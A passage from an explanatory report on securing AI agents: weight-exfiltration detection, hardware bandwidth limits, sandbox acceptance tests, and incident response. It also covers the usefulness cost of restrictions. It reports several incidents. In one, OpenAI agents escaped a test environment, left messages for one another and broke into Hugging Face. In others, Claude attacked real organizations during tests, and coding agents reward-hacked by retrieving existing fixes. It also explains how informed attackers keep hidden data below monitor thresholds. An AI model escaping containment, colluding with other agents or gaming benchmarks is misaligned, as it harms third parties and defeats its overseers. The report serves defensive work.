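| 34 GB a day (text at 3.4%) | 29 days | 1.8 days | 7 hours |

Compressing the text is still worthwhile, because without compression the thief might finish copying the weights before anyone could react. But a provider that serves many customers can't rely on the cap alone and also has to reduce the share of its traffic that a thief can use.

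### Replaying responses to find hidden data

A simple filter can catch raw weights in outgoing traffic, because they look nothing like ordinary text. A more careful attacker who controls the server can hide data in normal-looking replies by making small changes to the wording. Inference verification looks for such changes by checking whether the model would have produced each reply.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore produce the same reply. In the 2025 design by Rinberg and colleagues, a trusted log records each prompt, reply and seed. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the prompts with their seeds and looks for tokens that differ from the recorded replies.

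Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can calculate the probabilities for every position in a single pass instead of writing one token at a time. The server also needs to check only part of the traffic, as long as an attacker can't predict which part. The same check can also reveal ordinary software faults.

However, honest replies don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of tokens could change in this way. The verifier has to tolerate these changes, which lets an attacker hide a small amount of data.

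They tested the design on four open-weight models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. At that rate, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. If the thief could also compress the weights, 200 days would fall to 12.5 with 16-fold compression and to two with 100-fold compression. Lossless compression of the customers' text doesn't slow this kind of theft any further, because it preserves the hidden data along with the words.

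The paper reports its false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. The rate seems to apply to each token. If so, a 1% rate would almost guarantee a false alarm in a 500-token reply, while a 0.01% rate would cause one in about 5% of such replies.

The guarantee also holds only if the log and the verifying server are secure, every reply belongs to a recorded prompt, and the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages. Verification also can't detect a leak in text that the model itself wrote. If an agent read a weight file and copied its contents into a reply, a replay would confirm that the model had written that reply. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to read the weight files, even on servers that use verification.

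### A test that can run for months

A verifier that checks replies continuously needs a rule for combining weak evidence, and the 2025 paper left that rule to whoever deploys the system. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier detector classifies as dangerous. For every model, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of streams of 250 honest replies. It also missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed.

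Their own test, published in October 2026, adds up evidence across replies. It looks for mismatches where the winning token had a clear lead, since rounding rarely explains those. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one. λ controls how strongly each reply changes the evidence, and the monitor sets it using only earlier replies. If q is 0.1 and λ is at its maximum of 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a reply without one halves it. The full test averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of a clear lead.

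The alarm goes off when the average reaches 200. If the server is honest, the average isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200 (0.5%), however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 1%.

In the experiments, the new test raised no false alarms. It caught every attack by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who know the seed can tell which tokens are nearly tied and change only those. The table shows how often the test caught these attackers within 250 replies. The rates are in bits of hidden data per token.

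| Model | Lowest rate (0.007–0.010) | Middle rate (0.017–0.026) | Highest rate (0.030–0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their honest replies contained about three to four times as many mismatched tokens as those of the other two models, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design causes the difference. A busy server produces 250 replies very quickly, so a longer run might catch some leaks the test missed. But it wouldn't catch an attacker whose mismatches stayed within the rate expected from honest replies.

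Even undetected, these leaks are slow unless the thief compresses the weights. At four bytes per token, 1 TB of text a day is 250 billion tokens. At the highest rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, just under 1 GB would leak each day, so stealing 1 TB of weights would take almost three years. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut that to about 66 days, and compressing them 100-fold would cut it to about 11.

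Providers can make the attack harder by choosing tokens on a separate machine, so that a compromised server never has access to the seed. They can also stop giving customers the probabilities of alternative tokens, which the tested attacks needed to recover the hidden data, though slower attacks that use only the text would remain possible. Providers also have to calibrate the monitor on normal traffic while the server is known to be clean, and again after any major change in the software or in what customers ask.

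### What is too small to protect

Bandwidth limits protect model weights only because the weights are large. Many companies that run their own models start with openly published weights and add a private adapter trained on their own data. The adapter is the only part worth stealing, and it may be 10 to 200 MB. The table shows how quickly different assets could be exfiltrated. The last column is for a small company whose staff and agents send out 700 MB a day.

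| Asset | Cap of 1 TB a day | Cap of 100 GB a day | Cap of 700 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 1 day | 10 days | Almost 4 years |
| 200 MB adapter | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10 MB adapter | 1 second | 9 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 256-bit encryption key | Almost instant | Almost instant | Almost instant |

Verification helps with larger adapters. If it slowed a thief 200-fold, stealing a 200 MB adapter from the small company would take about 57 days, though a 10 MB one would take only three.

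This defense does little to protect keys. In the October tests, the monitor caught an informed attacker on Qwen3-32B fastest at the highest leak rate, typically after 30 replies, but a 256-bit key would leak in about 12 replies at that rate. The best protection for both keys and small adapters is to keep them where the agent can't reach them and only the software that runs the model can read them. Research ideas and training code are also small, so a laboratory that caps its bandwidth could still lose much of what a rival would need to build a similar model.

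### Hardware limits in the proposed SL5 standard

A software cap can fail if the attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a limit built into the hardware. SL5 (Security Level 5) is protection that could plausibly stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

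The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that also contains the default-deny rule. It puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved software, inside a larger network with no outside connections. AI models run experiments in that larger network, outside the enclaves, which keeps an agent's tools apart from the weight files.

Control SC-7(10) uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, and the limit holds even if nobody detects an attempt to steal the weights. This works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Where they aren't, the draft requires other controls.

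Any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Each enclave must stay within one building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. These restrictions could prevent training one model across several sites. The draft's speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites once a day on physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning before a reply leaves the enclave, or by sending out only combined results. A strong model inside the enclave could also write a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

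The draft lists specific bandwidth thresholds as an open question. As a rough example, suppose a laboratory wants the theft of 1 TB of weights to take at least a year. The enclave could then send out at most about 32 KB a second, or 8,000 tokens of uncompressed text. If the laboratory assumes that a thief can compress the weights 100 times, the limit falls to about 80 tokens a second for everyone who uses the enclave. Compressing the outgoing text to 10% of its size would raise that to about 800, which might be enough for a small research group but not for a service with millions of customers.

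## Testing the controls and responding when they fail

A control can appear in a system's settings without having any effect. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports a live check of six pods labelled "egress-denied". All six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software that created the pods installed the network block. That software now refuses the label unless it can enforce the block. A company has to test each control by attempting what it forbids, because reading the label would not have revealed this fault.

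### An acceptance test for each control

The online shop could run these tests with dummy accounts and data before its support agent goes live:

| Control | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | From inside the sandbox, contact an unlisted server that the shop owns, by name and by address, with and without the proxy | Every attempt fails, and nothing arrives at the server |
| Account binding | Send a permitted service a request with another account's key | The proxy refuses it |
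| Customer separation | Ask for a second test customer's record | The database returns nothing |
| Rate limit | Attempt 25 address corrections at once | 20 succeed and five fail |
| Spending cap | Give a test run $5 and start many calls together | The run stops before spending more than $5 |
| Revocation | Copy a test token, revoke it mid-session and use the copy | The copy stops working within the planned time |
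| Backups | Try to delete a dummy backup with the agent's credentials | The backup survives |

Each test of a forbidden action needs a matching test of a permitted action that must succeed, such as looking up the logged-in customer's order. Otherwise, a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass every egress test. An ordinary script should run the tests, because an agent might decline to try the forbidden action, which would leave the control untested.

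A refusal in a log is weak evidence that a control works, since the data may have left another way. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a case study of combined defences, uses software to check the outcome of each run rather than inferring it from block logs. The software compares files with their earlier contents and scans the receipts from outgoing requests. According to the study, a refusal labelled as the sandbox's may also come from an earlier check, in which case the run didn't test the sandbox. To test it, the shop can turn off the earlier checks in a test environment and try again.

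The tests should include faulty input. *WebAgents* (2026), a design for hosting agents, describes a bug found during development that made the system charge too little when a usage report was malformed. A similar fault could let an agent spend past its cap, so the shop should repeat the spending test with missing and malformed reports.

New rules also have to apply to connections that are already open. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents, closes every connection made under the old rules before it confirms a change. OpenShell can leave a data stream running after a rule change, so a test there should start a long transfer and withdraw permission halfway through.

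The shop should repeat the tests after any change to the sandbox, proxy, permissions or agent software, including automatic updates. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap, so the shop should also run the full set of tests regularly, perhaps once a month.

### Aborting when a start-up check fails

Some tests are quick enough to run every time a sandbox starts. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for coding agents in which each sandbox first tries to connect to three addresses used by cloud metadata services. If any of them answers, the run fails immediately. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents under security restrictions. It checks every restriction before each run, and discards and repeats any attempt that fails the check.

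A warning wouldn't be enough. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in about nine seconds, less time than most people need to read an alert. Aborting at the start also causes little disruption, because the agent hasn't yet done anything that someone would have to undo.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which Claude had attacked real organizations (summarized in Willison, 2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet available. Trying to reach an outside address before each run would have revealed the mistake.

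Controls that fail quietly can stay broken for a long time. Liu and colleagues' system also deletes the later history of each code repository, because that history contains the solution to the agent's task. To avoid interrupting training, they let a run continue even if the deletion failed, and one run went 240 steps without this control. They noticed the failure only after they started checking that the history was gone, instead of trusting the deletion command's report of success. In a run without the control, the share of attempts in which the agent looked at the later history rose from about 5% to 99% by step 200.

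A start-up check can raise a false alarm, for example when the test server is down. The software can retry in a fresh sandbox, but it shouldn't let anyone skip the check. A pass covers only what the check tried. Three blocked metadata addresses don't prove that the rest of the internet is out of reach, so the shop should also test an ordinary outside address. It should also repeat the check during long runs.

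### Logs, decoys and refused requests

For each action, the log should record the agent, the user it was working for, the tool and its arguments, the credential, the destination, the amount of data and the rule that allowed or refused the request. It should also record approvals and changes to the rules. Permitted requests matter as much as refused ones, because a leak through an approved service looks like any other successful call. The logging software should leave out passwords and keys so that they can't be stolen from the log.

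Decoy credentials can sometimes show what happens to data after it leaves, which logs can't do. A decoy looks like a real key but opens nothing, and the service it seems to belong to raises an alarm when anyone tries it. The shop could put one in a file that the support agent never needs. No legitimate program uses that key, so a single attempt shows that a person or agent has read the file. If every machine has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which machine the key came from. The shop could also add an invented customer to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would suggest that customer data had leaked.

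Decoys can also catch agents without malicious goals. An agent that searches for a token, as the PocketOS agent did, might well try a decoy before finding a real key. A lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing was stolen, though, because a thief may copy a decoy and never use it.

A rise in refused requests can have a harmless cause, and the pattern often helps to identify it:

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
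|---|---|---|
| Many agents try one new destination after an update | A package or service has moved | Confirm the move, then update the allowlist |
| One agent repeats the same request | The agent is stuck in a loop | Stop the task and fix the fault |
| One agent tries an unfamiliar destination after reading outside text | Prompt injection | Pause the agent and keep the text |
| One agent tries many destinations or credentials | The agent, or someone controlling it, is looking for a way out | Cut off the agent and investigate |

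A sudden fall also deserves attention, since the logging may have stopped or the agent may have found a route around the proxy.

### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. Isolating an agent in a virtual machine can prevent this software from monitoring what the agent does, as Anthropic's business customers found with Claude Cowork. The software can detect that the virtual machine is running, but not whether the agent inside it is editing a spreadsheet or collecting passwords.

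Cowork's event logs help with an investigation but may arrive too late to interrupt an attack. A company that builds its own sandbox can run a monitoring program inside it that sends records out immediately, though an agent that gains full control of the sandbox could switch the program off. Records from the egress proxy and credential proxy are harder to tamper with because they come from outside the sandbox, but they cover only what crosses its boundary. It is best to have both sets of records, with an alarm that goes off if the monitoring program stops reporting.

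### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with the usual safeguards off, and they looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company's controls failed.

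The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Their permitted connection out was to a shared package service, an internal mirror running software called Artifactory. Agents could store files on the mirror as well as read them, and many agents used the same credential. Agents in separate sandboxes left messages for one another on the service and eventually exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

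| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around then, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access | None recorded |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
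| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashed the package service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | The hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None until 19 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
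| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere | Told Hugging Face and cut outbound traffic |

Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended it two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI staff had seen several of the signs by early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages or understand their importance.

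OpenAI's repair after the crash was too narrow. It removed the shared credential, blocked the flawed functions and restricted what agents could request, but agents still escaped through the rebuilt service. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI left a weeks-old flaw in the server's operating system unpatched. A simple acceptance test would probably have missed the problem, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, and agents got out another way two days later. Acceptance tests can reveal a missing or broken control, but finding unknown flaws requires people or AI models to attack the system.

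The final response was also slow. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. In the same time, an agent copying the online shop's records at 50 a minute could have copied 16,700.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment and required stronger sandboxes. Its new design puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation and prevents that work from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also adding decoys, automated probes of the controls and a way to stop every test of a given type at once. An AI system reads the agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish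 within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is writing down who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight about a known case. OpenAI also paused training on a newer model in September after another agent got out.

The incident is little evidence of how often deployed agents attack the systems around them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the tendency to do so more than a hundredfold. But the faults in the controls could occur in any company that gives many agents one credential for a shared service and makes nobody responsible for acting on alerts.

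### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

Companies that rent a sandbox depend on its maker to fix such flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that could let data leave through an approved server. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out. As of 13 October, Vercel had no patch and, according to AIR, didn't yet know how to make one.

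The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its connection log would have looked normal. Customers waiting for a patch can remove every approved destination they don't need and keep real credentials out of the sandbox. Putting a decoy credential in the sandbox might also reveal a theft that doesn't show up in the log.

### The dispute over containment

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that sandboxes are enough, because the agents at OpenAI each had their own and still changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a place they could all reach. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green applies this concern to deployed agents, which share email, Slack and documents. A message that hijacks one agent could make it send the same message to the next, much as a computer worm spreads. Green cites OpenAI research in which models passed on such messages, though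 nobody has yet seen this happen outside research.

The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on any flaw in the sandbox. An allowlist will let the message through, since colleagues are legitimate recipients, and cutting off email would make many agents useless.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built for security work, and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent that is good at hacking. Such a machine includes too much software that the agent could attack, and even a harmless feature such as a display adds more.

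OpenAI's critics reply that its sandbox was simply poor, so the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better ones. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed a live package service, because they could have asked people or other agents to put packages in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally sit behind a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks that even an open-weight model from 2025 could have escaped this way if given suitable tools.

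OpenAI's later technical report mostly supports the critics. OpenAI required small, strongly isolated virtual machines in this environment only after the break-in, although one of its engineers had recommended them in a public talk on 1 July. But Keirstead was wrong to suspect that nobody was monitoring the environment, since OpenAI's tools did raise alerts.

Ordinary isolation can also work well against less capable agents. Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model 60 attempts at coding tasks with an open network and full repository histories, and it cheated in 19 of them. With the network blocked and the histories removed, it cheated in none of 60 attempts. That result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of about 5%, and the model was much weaker than those OpenAI was testing.

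Complete isolation was probably the right choice for OpenAI's test, because staff could have supplied the packages in advance, but it isn't possible for most deployed agents. The shop's agent has to read customers' messages and answer them, and a data diode would block one or the other. Green's argument therefore applies to such agents, but it is a reason to limit what a hijacked agent can do, not to give up on limits. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a gym-booking agent that could call only the permitted service but could act on other people's reservations there. That agent needed narrower permissions, because a tighter sandbox wouldn't have helped.

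A company deploying agents that are good at hacking should assume that any single boundary may fail. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, and their independence is essential. If two layers each stop 99% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets through both. But the second layer won't stop a thief whose stolen password opens both.

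### Emergency steps

When an alarm looks real, staff should be able to follow a written plan without calling a meeting first. One named person on every shift needs the authority to take the first three steps alone, since the company can undo them fairly easily if the alarm is false.

1. Cut egress at a point outside the agent's control, and close connections that are already open. This includes access to shared internal services. Pause the sandbox if possible instead of deleting it, because its memory may contain evidence.
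2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, not only those it seems to have used. Replace any key that can issue new credentials. At OpenAI, agents in a later run regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.
3. Freeze queued actions, such as scheduled deletions, unsent emails, pending refunds and tasks handed to sub-agents. Keep the queue itself, because it shows what the agent was about to do.
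4. Preserve evidence by copying the disks, memory, logs, prompts and current rules to storage that the agent could never reach. Preserved files allowed OpenAI and Hugging Face to discover that they were investigating the same incident.
5. Restore from a copy made before the first harmful action, issue new credentials and repeat every acceptance test. If nobody knows how the agent got out, the service it went through should stay off.
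6. Notify customers, partners and the authorities of what happened, what the agent reached and what they need to do.

Notification comes last because the earlier steps limit the damage, but people who are still at risk need a warning as soon as the company knows who they are. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of the 19 July alert, but by then a week had passed since the break-in, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials. Companies may also face short legal deadlines, such as the 72 hours that EU data protection law generally allows for reporting a breach of personal data to the regulator.

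The shop should rehearse the first three steps with a test agent and time them. At 50 records a minute, every ten minutes of delay in cutting off the agent would expose another 500 customers.

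## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

A control can pass every acceptance test and still be a bad choice if it also blocks work the company wants done. For example, the online shop's limit on address corrections will delay honest corrections on the busiest day of the year. A company that doesn't measure how much legitimate work a restriction blocks or delays can't tell whether the restriction is worth keeping, and it may learn about the worst problems only when people turn the restriction off.

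### Five separate costs

A single figure for "overhead" would combine costs that have different causes and remedies.

| Cost | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | The agent needs a site that isn't on the allowlist | Tasks completed with and without the restriction |
| Added time | The agent waits 40 minutes for an approval | Time per task, with waiting for people counted separately |
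| Computing overhead | A virtual machine has to start before each task | Tokens, processor time and memory per task |
| Engineering work | Someone writes the rules and keeps them current | Hours a week |
| Switched-off controls | A developer reruns blocked commands outside the sandbox | Share of sessions that run without the control |

Approvals let an agent finish some tasks it would otherwise fail, but more slowly, so a company that counts only completed tasks will miss the delay. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests recording whether the agent finishes, how often it interrupts its user, how long the policy checks take and how many tokens the agent uses.

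The easiest problem to miss is impatient staff switching off the controls, because tests with dummy tasks don't involve those staff. To find it, the company has to check the settings and logs of real sessions.

### Running the same tasks twice

To measure failed tasks, the shop can run 100 typical tasks twice, once with the restrictions and once without. Both runs need the same model version, instructions and starting data, so someone has to reset the test database between runs. The unrestricted run should use only dummy accounts and data.

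Suppose the agent completes 80 tasks without the restrictions and 74 with them. Suppose also that eight tasks succeeded only without the restrictions and two only with them, because models vary from run to run. The 95% confidence interval for the loss then runs from about zero to 12 tasks per 100. If the shop had used different tasks for the two settings, the interval would be nearly twice as wide, from a gain of about six tasks to a loss of about 18.

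Small tests show little about how much restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared an agent that called its tools directly with one behind an access control list, on 24 tasks without attacks. The restricted agent's completion rate was 13 percentage points lower, but the outcome changed on only three tasks, and the uncertainty interval ran from 25 points lower to no difference. Repeating each task several times gives a clearer answer. Reading the failures also helps, because some may come from a missing allowlist entry that takes a minute to add.

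The test should score the result, not how the agent reached it. If an agent can't reach a public package registry but gets the same package from the company's mirror, that should count as a success.

The shop can also calculate the share of legitimate requests that a control blocks:

legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests

Suppose the egress proxy refuses 60 of 2,000 requests, and a reviewer decides that 45 of the 60 were legitimate. If all 1,940 permitted requests were legitimate too, the proxy refused 45 of 1,985 legitimate requests, or about 2.3%. Even a much lower rate can disrupt long tasks. At the 0.4% false-refusal rate of Claude Code's auto mode, a task of 100 harmless commands has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false refusal, if the errors are independent.

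The company should measure how long each exception takes, from when the control refuses a request to when the agent can continue. The slowest cases matter most. If half of all exceptions take ten minutes but one in ten takes until the following Monday, staff will start looking for ways around the control. The company should also track what share of exception requests it grants. If it grants nearly all of them, either the rule is too strict or nobody is reading the requests.

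### ClawGuard with approvals refused and allowed

ClawGuard is a security layer that writes a new set of rules for each task. Before the agent calls any tool, the model lists the sites, files and commands that the user's request seems to need, and the user confirms the list. Software then checks every tool call against the list and some fixed rules. If the rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the user has to approve it.

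In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces task success on three benchmarks without attacks. WebArena has 812 tasks on realistic websites, AgentBench-OS has 166 tasks in a Linux system, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 real software problems reported on GitHub. Five models attempted the tasks with no restrictions, with ClawGuard refusing every call that needed approval, and with up to three approvals allowed per task. A task that needed more than three counted as a failure. The two middle columns show how much of the unrestricted agent's success remained.

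| Benchmark | Approvals refused | Up to three approvals | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 78.5% | 91.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentBench-OS | 88.8% | 94.9% | 3.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 94.9% | 98.8% | 5.6% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% | 5.0% |

These percentages are relative to the success rate without restrictions. The best model on WebArena, GPT-5.4, completed 52.0% of the tasks without restrictions. An agent that started at that rate and kept 78.5% of its success would complete about 41%.

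Success fell most on web tasks, probably because they involve so many different pages that the model can't list them all in advance. Coding tasks mostly use local files, so their rules are easier to write. Success also fell more for weaker models. When approvals were refused, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its success and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%, possibly because a weaker model writes less accurate rules for itself.

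Allowing up to three approvals recovered about three-fifths of the average loss, but someone has to be available to give them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully measure the long-term burden of approvals or how much the delays vary. Their token figures cover only completed tasks and so exclude agents that used many tokens and then failed.

### CaMeL, FIDES and newer systems

Information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from, has reduced agents' usefulness more in tests. Costa and colleagues tested one such system, FIDES, on AgentDojo's office tasks with GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

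| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES did better than the basic agent on every type of task except travel, where the policy still allowed many of the tools the basic agent needed.

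On banking tasks, FIDES scored 46 points below the unrestricted agent, but 34 of those points were lost even with the checks off, so refusals explain only part of the drop. The model had trouble with the design itself, for example by confusing the names of the variables that hide untrusted text. Better models reduce this loss. With the checks on, OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

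Other failures were intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a defence against prompt injection has to treat such instructions as untrusted. A company with many such tasks needs a way for a person to vouch for the file.

CaMeL's strictness also makes it less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, and it succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts with each of two models. The same paper introduces RANDORI, which kept roughly twice as much usefulness. Two other newer designs improve on FIDES. PRUDENTIA, from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, is built on FIDES but tells the model what the policy is, so the model can take it into account when planning. FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can enforce either FIDES's policy or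 one based on where the data came from.

| Test | Earlier design | Newer design |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo banking tasks | CaMeL: 37.5% | RANDORI: roughly double |
| AgentDojo with o3-mini, no approvals | FIDES: 50.1% | PRUDENTIA: 59.1% |
| AgentDojo with its built-in defence | FORGE with FIDES's policy: 33.2% | FORGE with its own policy: 62.5% |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tests used different models and settings. In the last row, with only the built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7% of tasks and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. FORGE's own policy cut the attack success rate to 0.9% but lowered task completion by 21 percentage points. FIDES's policy cut the attack success rate only slightly further, to 0.6%, and lowered task completion by another 29 points.

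*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that earlier studies overstated how much information-flow control reduces an agent's usefulness. They assumed that nobody could approve the protected agent's blocked actions, but they let the unprotected agent act without any approval. In practice, many companies require approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, an agent under that rule could complete only 24.3% of tasks without a person's help, so PRUDENTIA's 59.1% would be a large gain for those companies.

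PRUDENTIA also needs fewer approvals from users. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

The wording of a refusal can affect an agent's usefulness as much as the rule does. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested three responses to a forbidden tool call. Ending the task at the first violation cut task success by 36.2%. Letting the agent continue after a generic message cut it by 10.5%. When the message explained which rule the call had broken and where to find acceptable data, task success rose by 6.5% compared with no defence. All three responses stopped nearly every attack.

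The tasks in this test all contained attacks, so part of the gain came from guiding hijacked agents back to their work. Ordinary tasks would probably benefit less. The rules also took some effort to write, since a Claude model drafted them for each task using examples that Summers and colleagues had corrected by hand. On another benchmark, some rules were strict enough to block safe actions for one model, Kimi K2.5.

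### When closing the network takes away the answers

A score can also fall because a restriction stops an agent from cheating. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes such a case at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Liu and colleagues cite the result to support their own isolated tests.

SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix real bugs in public software projects. People have already fixed these bugs, so an agent can find the fix online or in the repository's later history. Cursor used an AI system to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 running at its highest effort setting. The system classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out.

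Cursor then removed the repository history and denied all network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These scores probably overstate how much isolation harms a coding agent. Opus 4.8 had apparently looked up the answers for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when those answers became unavailable. If it still solved the bugs it had originally solved unaided, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the bugs whose answers it had looked up. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions themselves did little harm. Some of the newer models' loss could still come from losing access to ordinary documentation, which the proxy also blocked.

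Other tests show the same effect. NIST reports that scores fell by about 15% after the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. In the 60 attempts Liu and colleagues compared, isolation cut the number of solved tasks from 39 to 30, but 19 of the original 39 had involved cheating.

Liu and colleagues also found a small drawback unrelated to cheating. Without network access, nine of the 500 tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became impossible to grade because their tests contact live websites. Agents solved each of these tasks when the network was open, but every offline attempt timed out.

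An engineer would want a company's agent to look up the published fix for a bug in a public software library, but bugs in the company's private code usually have no published fix. A benchmark of old public bugs is therefore a poor guide to how much isolation will reduce the agent's usefulness, and the company should use its own recent tasks to compare the agent's performance with and without network access.

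### Fewer prompts and more autonomy

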